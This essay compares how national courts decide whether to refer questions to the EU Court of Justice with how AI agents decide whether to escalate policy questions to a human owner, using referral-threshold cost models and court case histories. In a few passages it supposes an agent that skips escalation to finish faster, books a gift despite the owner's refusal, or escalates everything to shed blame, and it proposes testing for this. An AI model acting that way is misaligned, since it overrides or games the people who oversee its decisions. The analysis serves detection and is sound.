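# Strategic avoidance and strategic overuse of referral by courts and AI agents

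## How referral works and where the interpreter has discretion

Referral means sending a question of interpretation to a body with authority to answer it, instead of answering it oneself. Courts have long done this, and companies that let AI systems apply their internal rules now need something similar. Suppose an unpaid trainee brings a claim in a court in an EU member state. She relies on a directive, a type of EU law that member states have to carry over into their own legislation. The directive protects "workers", and the judges are unsure whether the word covers her. Suppose also that a company leaves decisions about gifts to an AI agent, a system that uses the company's tools to carry out tasks on its own. A supplier has offered an employee a free conference ticket. The gift policy forbids gifts worth more than fifty euros but allows "ordinary business hospitality", and the agent has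 no firm basis for deciding which rule covers the ticket.

The court can refer its question to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the agent can refer its question to the policy owner, the person or team responsible for saying what the gift policy means. Either can also decide the question without referring it. Because the court and the agent judge for themselves whether a question is hard enough to refer, a preference about the outcome can influence that judgement.

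### From question to judgment under Article 267

In the European procedure, Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives the Court of Justice jurisdiction to rule on what EU law means and on whether the acts of EU institutions are valid. Lawyers call the national court's question a preliminary reference because the answer comes before the national court gives judgment.

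National courts decide most questions of EU law without referring them to the Court of Justice. They read and apply EU law as part of their ordinary work, and Koen Lenaerts, the President of the Court of Justice, describes them as the courts of general jurisdiction for EU law (Lenaerts (2026), in *A Constructive Dialogue*).

When a doubt arises, any court or tribunal may refer a question if it considers that it needs the answer to give judgment. A court of last instance, whose decision nobody can appeal, must refer. This is usually a supreme court, but under the treaty wording a lower court also counts if there is no remedy against its decision.

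The stricter rule for courts of last instance comes from the purpose of references. *Cilfit Still Fits* (Millet, 2022) summarises an account by Michal Bobek, then an advocate general (a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule). On his account, each reference helps one court settle one dispute, but the duty to refer exists because the procedure as a whole keeps the interpretation of EU law uniform across the member states. A higher court can correct a trial court's misreading of the directive, but a misreading by a court of last instance stands, and other courts in the country may follow it.

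The parties can press for a reference, but the judges decide whether to make one. Spieker (2025), in *Debunking the reference champion*, a study of German courts, notes that the Court of Justice grants national courts the "widest discretion" to refer, at whatever stage of the case they think fit. National procedure can still restrict this discretion. Spieker describes German decisions under which a single judge who wants to refer may first have to hand the case to a chamber of three. One advocate general has argued that Article 267 rules out such a requirement, though the Court of Justice had avoided the question when Spieker wrote.

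After referring a question, the national court suspends its case. The parties wait, file further submissions and bear the extra cost. The Court of Justice of the European Union then interprets the provision. Since 1 October 2024, the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts, has done this work in six areas, according to the Judicial Network of the European Union's *News@JNEU* (2024).

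After the Court of Justice of the European Union answers, the national court decides the case in accordance with the ruling, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court's 2021 press release *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit*. In the trainee's case, the Court of Justice would explain what "worker" means in the directive. The national court would then decide whether she is one and what her employer owes her. The Court of Justice cannot enter that judgment itself, so its answer affects her only through the national court's decision.

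### The exceptions in CILFIT

The treaty text contains no exceptions to the duty to refer. The Court of Justice added three in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), known as CILFIT. Italian textile firms had paid a health inspection levy of 700 lire per quintal on imported wool and claimed that they owed only 70. They also relied on a European regulation that prohibited charges equivalent to customs duties on certain animal products. The ministry replied that wool was so obviously outside the regulation that Italy's Court of Cassation had no need to refer the question. The Court of Cassation then asked the Court of Justice whether the duty to refer allowed it to check first whether a reasonable doubt existed.

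The submissions in the case already contain most of the later argument. The firms wanted a duty to refer without any filter, and warned of a "serious risk" in letting national supreme courts decide which questions were reasonable. The Italian government wanted to exclude manifestly unfounded questions, and the Danish government thought that a merely theoretical doubt should not count. The European Commission accepted that courts could settle points whose answer was "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience", but said they should do so with the greatest caution and expected the legitimate cases to be very few.

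The Court of Justice accepted a filter, and released courts of last instance from the duty in three situations:

- **Irrelevance.** No possible answer could affect the outcome. If the trainee filed her claim too late, the meaning of "worker" makes no difference.
- **Acte éclairé.** The Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision. A ruling of 1963, *Da Costa*, had covered questions materially identical to an earlier one. CILFIT extended the exception to earlier decisions that had dealt with the same point of law, even if the questions were not strictly identical.
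- **Acte clair.** The right answer is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt.

A court that falls within an exception has no duty to refer, but it may still do so if it thinks a reference appropriate.

An outsider can check a claim of irrelevance or acte éclairé against something such as a time limit or an earlier ruling. Acte clair depends far more on judgement, and in 1982 the Court set demanding conditions for it. The national court had to be convinced that judges in the other member states and in Luxembourg would find the answer just as obvious. It also had to compare the equally authentic language versions of the text and remember that EU law has its own terminology, so that a "worker" under the directive need not be a worker under national labour law. Finally, it had to read the provision in the context of EU law as a whole, considering that law's objectives and current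 state of development. Advocate General Wahl remarked in 2015 that, if the conditions were read literally, a true acte clair seemed about as likely as an encounter with a unicorn. Krommendijk (2020), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, cites the remark in describing a wider gap between CILFIT in theory and in practice.

### Acte clair after Consorzio

The Court returned to these conditions in 2021, in *Consorzio Italian Management*. Firms that cleaned Italian railway stations wanted a review of their contract price. The Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, had already referred questions once, and the firms asked it to refer more. Bobek used his opinion to propose a new test. A court of last instance would have to refer a general issue of interpretation that had, objectively, more than one reasonably possible answer and that existing case law did not resolve. The judges declined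 to replace CILFIT. They kept the three exceptions and restated the conditions for acte clair, which Millet and the Court's own press release set out as follows:

- The court must be convinced that the interpretation would be equally obvious to the other courts of last instance in the member states and to the Court of Justice.
- It must take account of the characteristic features of EU law, the difficulties of interpreting it and the risk of divergent decisions within the Union.
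- It need not examine every language version, but it must bear in mind the divergences it knows of, particularly those that the parties have pointed out and that have proved real.
- The existence of other possible readings does not create a reasonable doubt if none of them seems sufficiently plausible to the court.
- If it knows of conflicting lines of case law, at home or between member states, it must be particularly vigilant.

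Most of these conditions depend on what the court itself knows or believes. It must be *convinced*, it must take into account the divergences it *knows of*, and an alternative reading counts if it seems plausible *to that court*. The same court then decides whether it has met the conditions. It does not need permission from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may never hear of the case. In 2021 the Court of Justice said that national courts of last instance carry this responsibility "independently and with all the requisite attention". It repeated the formula in *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026) and insisted that any court relying on an exception give specific reasons.

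Commentators disagree about how much room this leaves. Bobek complained that the Court of Justice did not apply its own criteria consistently, citing two judgments from the same day in September 2015. In *X and van Dijk*, a disagreement between a lower court and a supreme court in the same country did not necessarily establish a reasonable doubt. In *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, disagreement among courts across the Union did require a reference. He also found that national courts used their own tests instead, such as whether the question posed a "serious difficulty". Millet accepts that courts use different standards and that the line between a possible reading and a plausible one is not very clear, but sees the flexibility as partly a strength, since there is no shortage of references overall. Both views can be right, because a flexible test spares a careful court many pointless references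 but also gives a court that would rather keep a case a respectable reason not to refer it.

### Court and agent compared

The parts of the European procedure have counterparts in a company that uses AI agents.

| Part | EU law | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | National court | AI agent |
| Rule | Directive, regulation or treaty article | Gift policy or other internal rule |
| Authoritative interpreter, whose answer is meant to bind | Court of Justice | Policy owner |
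| Referral | Preliminary reference | Escalation: the agent passes the decision to a human |
| Earlier answers | Case law | The policy owner's recorded decisions |
| While waiting | Suspended case | Request on hold |

The exceptions to referral also carry over to the agent. If the employee has already turned the ticket down, the question is irrelevant. If the policy owner ruled last month that conference tickets from suppliers count as gifts, the question is acte éclairé, provided that the company keeps such rulings where the agent can find them. The case of a supplier's branded pen is acte clair. The *Consorzio* condition would usefully require the agent to have good grounds for thinking that the policy owner, and others who apply the same policy, would find its reading as obvious as it does. Agreement from a second copy of the same model would be weak support, since both copies are likely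 to make the same mistake.

National courts have a constitutional independence that AI agents lack. A national court does not owe its existence or its powers to the Court of Justice, and a constitutional court may regard itself as answerable to the national constitution first. An agent has only the authority its organization has delegated to it, and the organization can take that authority back. An argument that a court may sometimes resist a binding answer therefore needs a separate justification before it can apply to an agent.

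Courts also explain themselves in public, so others can examine a judgment that declines to refer. Some national constitutional courts check compliance with the duty to refer, Millet notes, and the European Court of Human Rights reviews whether courts have justified a refusal. An agent that approves the conference ticket without asking may leave only an approved request as a record. Nobody will learn that the request raised a question unless the company logs the agent's reasoning and somebody reads the log.

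### Three kinds of misuse

An interpreter can misuse this discretion in three ways. *Strategic avoidance* means not referring a question that should be referred, to keep control of the outcome. *Defiance* means referring a question and then refusing to apply the answer. *Strategic overuse* means referring questions for a purpose other than getting a needed answer, such as gaining leverage, causing delay or shedding responsibility. Each has an honest counterpart that can look the same to an observer.

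A supreme court that prefers a narrow reading of "worker", and expects the Court of Justice in Luxembourg to read it broadly, can avoid referral by declaring the narrow reading obvious. A court that has missed a conflicting foreign judgment may declare the same thing in good faith. Some judges hardly know the procedure. Krommendijk reports research by Geursen on courts in the overseas countries and territories of EU member states, only two of which, both French, had ever referred. Based on a questionnaire and interviews with Dutch judges there, Geursen attributed the lack of referrals to unfamiliarity with the possibility of referring.

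A wrong answer also does not prove a bad motive. In 2018 the Court of Justice found France in breach of the duty to refer because the Conseil d'État, its highest administrative court, had not referred a follow-up question. The Court relied in part on the fact that the Conseil's interpretation differed from the one the Court later adopted. Krommendijk points out that such differences arise quite regularly, and doubts that they always amount to a breach. They are even weaker evidence that a court avoided referral strategically.

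Defiance is easier to recognise because there is an answer on record to compare with the judgment. In the two best-known clashes of recent years, the Danish Supreme Court (*Ajos*) and the German Federal Constitutional Court (*PSPP*) referred questions to Luxembourg and then declined to follow the answers, so these are cases of defiance rather than avoidance. A court may also misunderstand a ruling it is trying in good faith to apply. EU law provides for this, since *Consorzio* requires a court of last instance to refer again when it has trouble understanding the scope of a ruling. Millet reads this passage as arguably a response to *PSPP*.

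Overuse is harder to establish than avoidance because a court with no duty to refer may still do so, and an unnecessary reference may only reflect caution. Evidence of strategic overuse therefore has to concern the court's purpose in referring. Spieker finds that German courts use references to contest the reach of EU law and to strengthen their position against the legislature, the executive and higher courts. He counts the *PSPP* reference among those used to contest EU law, so a court can strategically overuse referral and then defy the ruling it receives in the same case.

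An agent could misuse escalation in the same ways. It could approve a ticket because asking would delay the task, ask the policy owner and then book the ticket despite a refusal, or escalate every trivial gift so that no mistake counts as its own. We can test whether such conduct is strategic without a theory of the agent's inner motives, by checking whether how often it asks changes with what it stands to gain when the questions are equally difficult. An agent would show this pattern if it escalated doubtful tickets on a quiet day but approved equally doubtful ones when its score depended on finishing by noon.

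## How a private stake shifts the decision to refer

To judge whether an interpreter asks too rarely or too often, we need to know when an interpreter with no private stake would ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works this out for AI agents with a short cost calculation that applies equally well to a judge.

### The threshold without a private stake

An agent has a question in front of it and a best answer. Let p be the probability that this answer is right. If the agent acts on it, a right answer costs nothing and a wrong one costs c_w, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. If the agent escalates, a human has to spend time on the question, which costs c_l. DiSorbo and Ju assume that c_w is larger than c_l, since otherwise asking would never pay. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

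c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the best referral threshold, and the interpreter should refer when its probability of being right is lower than this. Suppose we count the policy owner's time as a loss of 1 and a wrong decision about the conference ticket as a loss of 4. The threshold is then 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An agent with a 70% chance of being right should ask, because acting would lead to an average loss of 1.2, compared with 1 for asking. If its chance of being right is 80%, the average loss from acting falls to 0.8, so the agent should decide for itself.

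DiSorbo and Ju prove in their first theorem that, if the agent estimates p accurately, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. The proof assumes that some questions fall near the threshold. If every question were either trivial or hopeless, many thresholds would do equally well.

In their second theorem, DiSorbo and Ju show that when an agent applies the right threshold but misjudges its own accuracy, its expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. If the agent overestimates its probability of being right, p, by a constant amount μ, it escalates only when p + μ is below 0.75, so its effective threshold is 0.75 − μ. With μ = 0.15, that threshold is 0.60. An agent with a 65% chance of being right then believes it has an 80% chance and acts, at an average cost of 1.4, when escalating would have cost 1. An agent that underestimates itself by the same amount has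 an effective threshold of 0.90. With an 85% chance of being right, it believes it has a 70% chance and escalates, at a cost of 1, when acting would have cost 0.6 on average. DiSorbo and Ju also measured the thresholds of eight language models, which differed widely, but the theorems do not depend on those measurements.

The calculation assumes that whoever answers the question gets it right. Somssich and Szalai (2022), in *Economic Analysis of Preliminary References*, drop this assumption. In their model, a judge refers if the resulting increase in the chance of a correct decision, multiplied by the difference in value between a good and a bad decision, exceeds the cost of referring. Say the judge in the trainee's case has a 0.6 chance of reading "worker" correctly. If a ruling from Luxembourg would bring certainty, the gain is 0.4, which is worth 1.6 when an error costs 4, so the judge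 should refer under both models. If the ruling would be so general that it raised the judge's chance only to 0.8, the gain is worth 0.8, which is less than the cost of 1. The judge can also consult colleagues or academics instead, and then a reference is worthwhile only if its extra accuracy is worth more than its extra cost.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar result for an AI model that can hand a task to a stronger but fallible model. If the stronger model is right with probability q, the threshold at the last step of the task is q − c_l/c_w in DiSorbo and Ju's notation. With q = 0.9 and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Doubt about the quality of the answer is therefore a good reason to refer less, and a judge who declines to refer because they expect a vague ruling may have no strategic motive.

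### Adding a private stake

So far the interpreter has weighed only the total cost to everyone. The following illustrative extension, which is not from DiSorbo and Ju, keeps c_l = 1 and c_w = 4 and gives the interpreter something of its own to gain or lose.

An interpreter might receive a private benefit a whenever it keeps the decision. For a court, this could be control over national labour law, and for an agent, a higher score for finishing by noon. Referring then reduces the interpreter's payoff by c_l + a, because it also loses the benefit, and its threshold falls to 1 − (c_l + a)/c_w. The threshold is 0.5 when a = 1 and zero when a = 3, at which point the interpreter never refers. We call this interpreter the keeper.

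Another interpreter, the asker, suffers extra blame b for its own errors and bears only a share s of the burden of referring, because other people do most of the work of answering. The asker's expected loss is (1 − p) × (c_w + b) if it decides and s × c_l if it refers, so it refers when p is below a threshold of 1 − s × c_l/(c_w + b). With b = 1 and s = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.96. Most of the increase comes from the asker's reduced share of the burden, which alone would raise the threshold to 0.95, while blame alone would raise it to 0.80.

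Two questions, one hard and one fairly easy, separate the keeper from the asker:

| Chance of being right | Total cost of deciding | Total cost of referring | Best choice | Keeper (threshold 0.5) | Asker (threshold 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Refer | Decides | Refers |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | Decide | Decides | Refers |

The keeper wrongly keeps the question with p = 0.6, because its loss is 1.6 if it decides and 2 if it refers. The asker wrongly refers the question with p = 0.9, because its loss is 0.5 if it decides and only 0.2 if it refers. Each mistake adds 0.6 to the total loss. Each interpreter handles the other question correctly, so an auditor who looked only at hard questions would find the keeper's mistake and miss the asker's.

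The overall cost of the two thresholds depends on the mix of questions. If questions were spread evenly over all values of p, the average cost per question would be 0.875 at the best threshold, about 0.96 at the asker's and 1 at the keeper's. Referring every question would also cost 1 per question, so this keeper would save nothing by choosing which ones to refer. These figures treat c_l as fixed, although the cost of a referral can rise when reviewers have a queue.

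A court can also have a low threshold without gaining anything from keeping the decision. Glavina (2020), in *To Refer or Not to Refer, That Is the (Preliminary) Question*, notes that the Court of Justice can neither pay national judges for referring nor directly sanction a court that fails to refer. Instead, the member state can face sanctions and may owe damages. If a court bore only half of the loss from an error, its threshold would be 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, the same as the keeper's.

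An honest interpreter that overestimates its accuracy by 0.25 also has an effective threshold of 0.5, so its referral rate alone cannot distinguish it from the keeper. Removing the private benefit can, because only the keeper will then refer more.

Private stakes can also cancel each other out. An interpreter with a = 1, b = 1 and s = 0.2 has a threshold of 1 − 1.2/5 = 0.76, almost exactly the best one. If its organization removed only the private benefit, the threshold would rise to 0.96 and the interpreter would refer far too much. So a sensible referral rate is only weak evidence that an interpreter has no private stake.

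### When the expected answer matters

The keeper wants to hold on to a decision whatever the answer would be, but a court may instead care which answer it gets. In a hypothetical example, courts differ in how broadly they read "worker" in the trainee's directive, on a scale from 0 (narrowest) to 1 (broadest). The country's superior court is at 0 and the Court of Justice, as the authoritative interpreter, is at 1. Every court knows these positions and wants the final result to be as close as possible to its own.

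A lower court wants to rule at 0.7 but expects the employer to appeal and the superior court to move the result to 0, which is 0.7 away from what the lower court wants. The lower court does better by referring, because the result would then be 1, only 0.3 away, and the ruling from Luxembourg would bind the superior court too.

A lower court at 0.3 faces the same two possible results but has the opposite preference, because 0 is 0.3 away from its position and 1 is 0.7 away. It does better by not referring the case, even though it expects to lose on appeal. A court of last instance at 0.3 has even more reason not to refer, because nobody can appeal its ruling and it gets exactly the result it wants.

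All of these courts are certain how the Court of Justice would answer, so the difficulty of the question does not affect their choice. A court of last instance at 0.7 would also decline to refer. If this were their only motive, the courts with the strictest duty to refer would have the least reason to do so.

Tridimas and Tridimas (2004), in *National courts and the European Court of Justice*, build a model around this motive. It belongs to public choice theory, which treats officials as people who pursue their own goals under constraints, although in this model the judges' goals rest on their ideas of justice and not on profit. A court that refers receives U(E), the value it places on the ruling from Luxembourg, minus any price S for the service. A court that decides alone receives U(C), the value of its preferred ruling, if that ruling survives, which happens with probability P. Otherwise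 a higher national authority imposes its own position, worth U(G) to the court, and the court suffers a further loss Q to its reputation and its judges' careers. The court refers if

U(E) − S > P × U(C) + (1 − P) × [U(G) − Q].

The line example fits into this formula if we measure value as minus the distance from the court's position and set S and Q to zero. The lower court at 0.7 then refers only if the chance of reversal is above about 43%. If reversal also damages its reputation by 0.3, a chance above 30% is enough. Even if reversal were certain, the lower court at 0.3 would refer only if its reputational loss were more than 0.4. The formula omits an easier option for this court, which is to adopt the superior court's reading from the start.

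Tridimas and Tridimas count the legislature among the higher authorities. A parliament can pass a new statute to override a supreme court, but it has much more trouble undoing a ruling of the Court of Justice. A court of last instance that expects to be overridden this way therefore has a policy reason to refer, a reason the simple line example leaves out.

In their paper's version of the line, the Court of Justice is more accommodating. It moderates its ruling to keep the support of the national court that referred the case, and to avoid new legislation by the member states' governments. Suppose that national policy stands at 0 and the national court's preferred policy is 0.3. The national court prefers any ruling between 0 and 0.6 to the existing policy, so it would refer if it expected the Court of Justice to stop short of 0.6. A national court gains from not referring only if it and the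 Court of Justice are on opposite sides of existing policy, because any move towards the Court of Justice's position would then make it worse off.

The two versions therefore give different results for the court at 0.3, depending on whether the Court of Justice adapts its answers to the court that asks. The Court of Justice probably has limited room to do so, since one ruling has to serve courts in every member state.

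### Referral as insurance against the government

A court may also worry that the government will ignore its judgment. *Can International Courts Enhance Domestic Judicial Review?* (Krehbiel and Cheruvu, 2020) models referral as a kind of insurance against this. In the model, the court decides whether to refer and then rules for or against a greater role for international law. If it rules in favour, the government chooses whether to comply.

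The government values the disputed policy at α. If it defies the judgment, it loses β if the national court ruled alone and κ if the court referred the case first. A reference can increase the loss from defiance because voters trust the international court, the case attracts publicity or other member states object. The national court gains λ if the government complies and loses ε by referring.

Suppose, for illustration, that β = 2 and κ = 5. A government that values the policy at 1 will comply in any case, so the court doesn't refer. A government that values it at 6 will defy the court in any case, so the court rules for the government without referring. If the government values it at 3, a reference turns defiance into compliance, and the court refers if the value it places on compliance (λ) is greater than the burden of referring (ε). If the burden is greater, the court gives in to the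 government. If a reference would make defiance less damaging to the government, so that κ is below β, the court never refers.

Krehbiel and Cheruvu give the example of the Polish Supreme Court, which in 2018 asked the Court of Justice about the government's judicial reforms. The government had already refused to comply with the Supreme Court's decisions, and the Supreme Court had reason to think a ruling from the Court of Justice would carry more weight.

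When the court in this model gives in without referring, it does so because it cannot enforce the European reading it wanted, though an observer could easily mistake this for strategic avoidance. Krehbiel and Cheruvu assume throughout that the court favours a wider role for international law and that the government opposes it. Their model therefore cannot represent a court of last instance at 0.3 that wants to keep the Court of Justice out.

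The models also treat the burden of referring differently. Tridimas and Tridimas stress that national courts pay the Court of Justice nothing, so demand for rulings exceeds supply and a queue forms. The average wait rose from 12 months in 1983 to 21.4 months in 1998. Dyevre and Lampach, in *The Choice for Europe*, emphasise that drafting a reference takes time and effort, particularly for a judge who knows little EU law, and that the eventual answer may be unwelcome. An Italian judge quoted by Krehbiel and Cheruvu compared the work to writing ten judgments. The two accounts are compatible, because a judge must still do the work of preparing a reference even if the Court charges nothing for its ruling. An agent that can escalate with a single message probably bears a much smaller share of the burden than a judge does, which makes the asker's mistake more tempting for it.

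### Duty, habit and reputation

All these models treat referral as a choice between outcomes, but some judges refer because the law requires it. We could add this duty to the line example as a loss d from breaking it, and the court of last instance at 0.3 would then refer if d were greater than 0.7. This would still miss the effect of the acte clair exception, which the court applies to itself. A judge who wants to keep the case may sincerely come to believe that the answer is clear, and then d no longer applies.

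Habit can keep judges from comparing the drawbacks of referring and not referring. Dyevre and Lampach cite surveys and interviews in Germany, Poland and the Netherlands in which judges often gave complexity and lack of knowledge as reasons for avoiding the procedure. Somssich and Szalai expect fewer references where national courts have settled on a reading of the law, even if the judge suspects that the EU Court of Justice would reject it. A higher court is unlikely to overturn the usual reading, and colleagues may resent a reference that casts doubt on their past judgments.

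Tridimas and Tridimas include reputation only as the damage that follows a reversal, but a judge can also gain reputation by referring. Somssich and Szalai describe judges who dislike an established line of case law but do not want a conflict with their colleagues, and who admire the judge who finally challenges it with a reference. Dyevre and Lampach assume that judges value professional reputation, policy and free time, and that a heavy caseload pushes them to close cases quickly.

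These wider motives can reverse the prediction for the highest courts. LSE's *Which courts are driving legal integration in Europe* (2019) argues that such courts stand to benefit from referring, because their main work is finding and developing the law and because they lose less by spending time on a reference. On the line from 0 to 1, a court of last instance had no reason to refer unless it already agreed with Luxembourg. A court that also wants to help shape EU law may refer a case it could have kept.

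## Declining to ask, and how much of it is strategic

A court of last instance that wants to decide a question of EU law itself can avoid its duty to refer by declaring the disputed point clear, or by choosing a legal test that leaves the Court of Justice no question to answer. A lower court can avoid referring more easily, by leaving the question to a higher court that may never hear the case. Courts can also do any of these things without strategic intent. Researchers who have counted unreferred questions or interviewed judges have found plenty of evidence of caution, overwork and unfamiliarity, but much less clear evidence of strategy.

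### Declaring a disputed point clear

Germany's highest tax court, the Federal Fiscal Court, took this route in a long dispute over direct effect. A provision of EU law has direct effect if people can rely on it in a national court even though their state has not written it into national law. During the 1970s the Court of Justice extended this effect to directives, and in 1977 it let individuals rely on a directive about turnover tax. According to Spieker, this led to hundreds of thousands of tax refund claims in Germany.

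In July 1981 the Federal Fiscal Court held that there was "no reasonable doubt" that directives could not have direct effect. The Court of Justice's own rulings supported direct effect, and it did not accept the acte clair exception until *CILFIT* a year later. When a lower German court referred the same issue, the Federal Fiscal Court sent the Court of Justice a copy of its decision. The Court of Justice reaffirmed its case law in *Becker* (1982).

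The Federal Fiscal Court openly broke with the Court of Justice in *Kloppenburg*. A lower tax court had referred the question again, and in 1984 the Court of Justice repeated that individuals could rely on a directive that their state had failed to implement. In April 1985, the Federal Fiscal Court rejected this reading on appeal and decided the case without a new reference. It argued that the Court of Justice could not use interpretation to give the Community legislative powers in a field where the treaty allowed only directives.

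The Federal Constitutional Court reversed this in April 1987. It found that the Court of Justice had stayed within sound legal interpretation, so German courts had to accept its rulings. As a court of last instance, the Federal Fiscal Court should have referred the question if it wanted to depart from them. By deciding alone, it had infringed the constitutional right to a lawful judge, which guarantees people access to the court with jurisdiction over their case. For questions that a German court must refer, that includes the Court of Justice.

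The Federal Fiscal Court knew the rulings it was contradicting, so ignorance cannot explain this episode. After a similar judgment in 1966, German taxpayers reportedly filed 332,000 administrative appeals, and more than 24,500 cases reached the tax courts. The Federal Fiscal Court referred the matter back to Luxembourg, voiced its concerns and received the same answer. By 1981 it had good reason to expect that another reference would bring another unwelcome ruling.

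Its judges may still have sincerely believed that they had the better reading of the treaty. That would explain their disagreement with the Court of Justice, but it would not make the legal point clear, because a court can be confident of its own view while knowing that others reject it. The 1985 judgment also comes close to defiance, because it rejected an answer the Court of Justice had given in the same case. It differs from defiance in that a lower court had asked for that answer, and the Constitutional Court found the fault in the failure to ask again.

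Counting references would not have exposed this behaviour, because a court can refer cases often and still keep back the questions it cares about most. Spieker reports that the Federal Fiscal Court has sent 362 cases to Luxembourg since the procedure began, more than any other court in Europe.

### Choosing a test that leaves nothing to refer

Hong Kong's courts have a duty to refer that resembles the one in Article 267. The Basic Law, the territory's constitutional document under Chinese sovereignty, gives the final power to interpret it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature. Article 158 lets Hong Kong's courts interpret provisions within the territory's autonomy themselves. Other provisions concern the central government's responsibilities or its relationship with Hong Kong. If the meaning of one of these will affect a judgment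 that cannot be appealed, the Court of Final Appeal must first ask the Standing Committee to interpret it.

In *Ng Ka Ling v Director of Immigration* (January 1999), children born on the mainland to Hong Kong residents claimed the right to live in the territory. Article 24 of the Basic Law counted them as permanent residents, but Article 22 required people from other parts of China to obtain approval before entering. Article 22 arguably concerned the relationship with the central government, which would have required a reference to Beijing. The Court of Final Appeal asked which provision it *predominantly* had to interpret. It chose Article 24, which lay within Hong Kong's autonomy, and decided the whole case, including the effect of Article 22, without a reference.

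The Court explained this choice openly, saying that Hong Kong would lose a substantial part of its autonomy if the Court had to refer a question about Article 24 merely because another provision bore on it. The test therefore served to keep decisions in Hong Kong, but it was not necessarily a pretext. Article 158 does not expressly say what to do when a case involves both kinds of provision, so a court acting in good faith had to fill the gap somehow.

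Hong Kong's government feared that more than a million mainland residents would gain the right to move there, and it asked Beijing for help. In June 1999 the Standing Committee issued its own interpretation, which required the children to obtain mainland approval. The Committee also stated that the Court should have referred the question. The parties who had won kept the benefit of their judgment, but Hong Kong's courts had to follow the new interpretation in later cases. That December the Court of Final Appeal accepted that the Standing Committee could interpret the Basic Law at any time, even if no court had asked.

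The Court of Justice cannot step in like this. If a national court decides a question itself instead of referring it, the Court of Justice has to wait until another court refers the question or somebody brings a different kind of case, such as an action by the Commission against the member state. A national court that avoids a reference therefore runs a much smaller risk of being quickly overruled than the Court of Final Appeal did.

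The nearest EU equivalent to the Hong Kong test is the irrelevance exception, because a court has some freedom to choose the grounds of its decision. In the trainee's case, the judges could dismiss the claim on a point about her contract without deciding what "worker" means. Nilsson (2026), in *How Swedish Courts Give Reasons when Deciding not to Refer*, recalls that in 1966 the legal scholar Robert Anthony predicted that courts would find it most convenient to "circuminterpret" European law and fall back on their own law.

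### Leaving the question to another court

A lower court can usually decline to refer lawfully, because Article 267 only permits it to ask. German procedure gives lower courts another reason to hold back. In many civil and administrative cases, a losing party can appeal only if the court that gave the judgment grants leave. That court must do so if the case has "fundamental significance", and Spieker explains that a case qualifies when the court of last instance will probably have to refer a question. The lower judge can therefore grant leave and let a higher court make the reference. Spieker says lower courts often do this.

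The arrangement works as long as somebody appeals. If the losing party runs out of money or patience, the lower court's reading stands, even though the judge thought the question deserved a reference.

In small claims, there is also a risk that a court fails to refer when it must and nobody notices. A party to a German civil case can appeal without the judge's leave only if more than about 600 euros is at stake. Suppose an airline passenger claims 250 euros for a delayed flight under an EU regulation, and the judge neither refers the disputed point nor grants leave to appeal. Nobody can appeal, so the local court was the court of last instance and had a duty to refer. The passenger, who does not need a lawyer for such a claim, will probably never find out about that duty, and the judge may not have noticed it either.

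Among the higher courts, who has the duty to refer can depend on the value of the case, which Spieker thinks even experienced practitioners find confusing. If a second-instance court refuses leave to appeal, the losing party can challenge the refusal only if the case is worth more than 20,000 euros. That challenge counts as a remedy, so the duty then falls on the third-instance court. Otherwise it stays with the second-instance court. Each court can easily assume that the other is responsible for referring the question.

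A supreme court can also leave a question unreferred by refusing to hear the case. By the end of 2001, seven years after Sweden joined the EU, its Supreme Court had made only two references. In 2004 the European Commission objected that Sweden's highest courts were refusing leave to appeal without referring questions or giving reasons, so neither the parties nor the Commission could check whether the courts had respected their duty to refer. Parliament responded with a law that required reasons, and the Commission dropped the matter. Nilsson quotes Bo Svensson, a former president of the Supreme Court, who told Swedish Radio about the new rules: "The Supreme Court will continue to act as it always has".

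Svensson's remark is unenthusiastic about outside supervision, but it does not show that the Supreme Court was protecting particular outcomes. The court takes few cases and has always explained its refusals in one standard sentence, so it might have resisted the change out of habit.

### A costly silence in Norway

Courts can also do great harm by not asking, even when they have nothing obvious to gain from that choice. Norway is outside the EU but applies much of the EU's law through the European Economic Area (EEA). Norwegian courts may ask the EFTA Court, a separate court in Luxembourg, how to interpret those rules. Its answers are advisory, and the agreement that created the procedure does not expressly oblige even a supreme court to use it.

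For years the Norwegian welfare administration, NAV, required people on sickness benefit and some other benefits to stay in Norway unless they had permission to travel. European rules on social security and free movement restricted its power to apply this requirement to travel to other EEA countries. Prosecutors nevertheless charged recipients with fraud for undeclared stays abroad, and courts convicted dozens of them, some of whom went to prison. NAV admitted the error publicly in October 2019.

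The criminal courts did not refer the question to the EFTA Court while these convictions accumulated. The Supreme Court referred it in 2020 while reviewing one of the cases, and acquitted the defendant in 2021 after receiving the answer. An official inquiry had meanwhile found that administrators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges had all overlooked the European rules.

The judges had no evident stake in convicting people who had been on holiday in Spain, and the defence lawyers, whose clients stood to gain most from the European rules, missed them too. A shared oversight explains this better than strategy does. The case also shows a limit of using a confidence threshold to decide when to refer. If a wrongful conviction is twenty times as bad as a reference, the best threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so a judge should refer any question she is less than 95% sure about. But a judge who doesn't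 notice the question feels certain, so even a very high threshold won't lead to a reference.

### What Swedish courts do when somebody asks

Most research on references starts from the questions that reached Luxembourg, which leaves out the courts that decided not to ask. To include them, Nilsson (2026), in *The Questions That Never Came*, searched a nearly complete database of Swedish judgments from 2013 to 2021 for explicit mentions of a possible reference, and added the references that Swedish courts had made. After merging near-identical cases, Nilsson had 728 from roughly 1.5 million judgments. The courts referred a question in 60 of them, or 8%.

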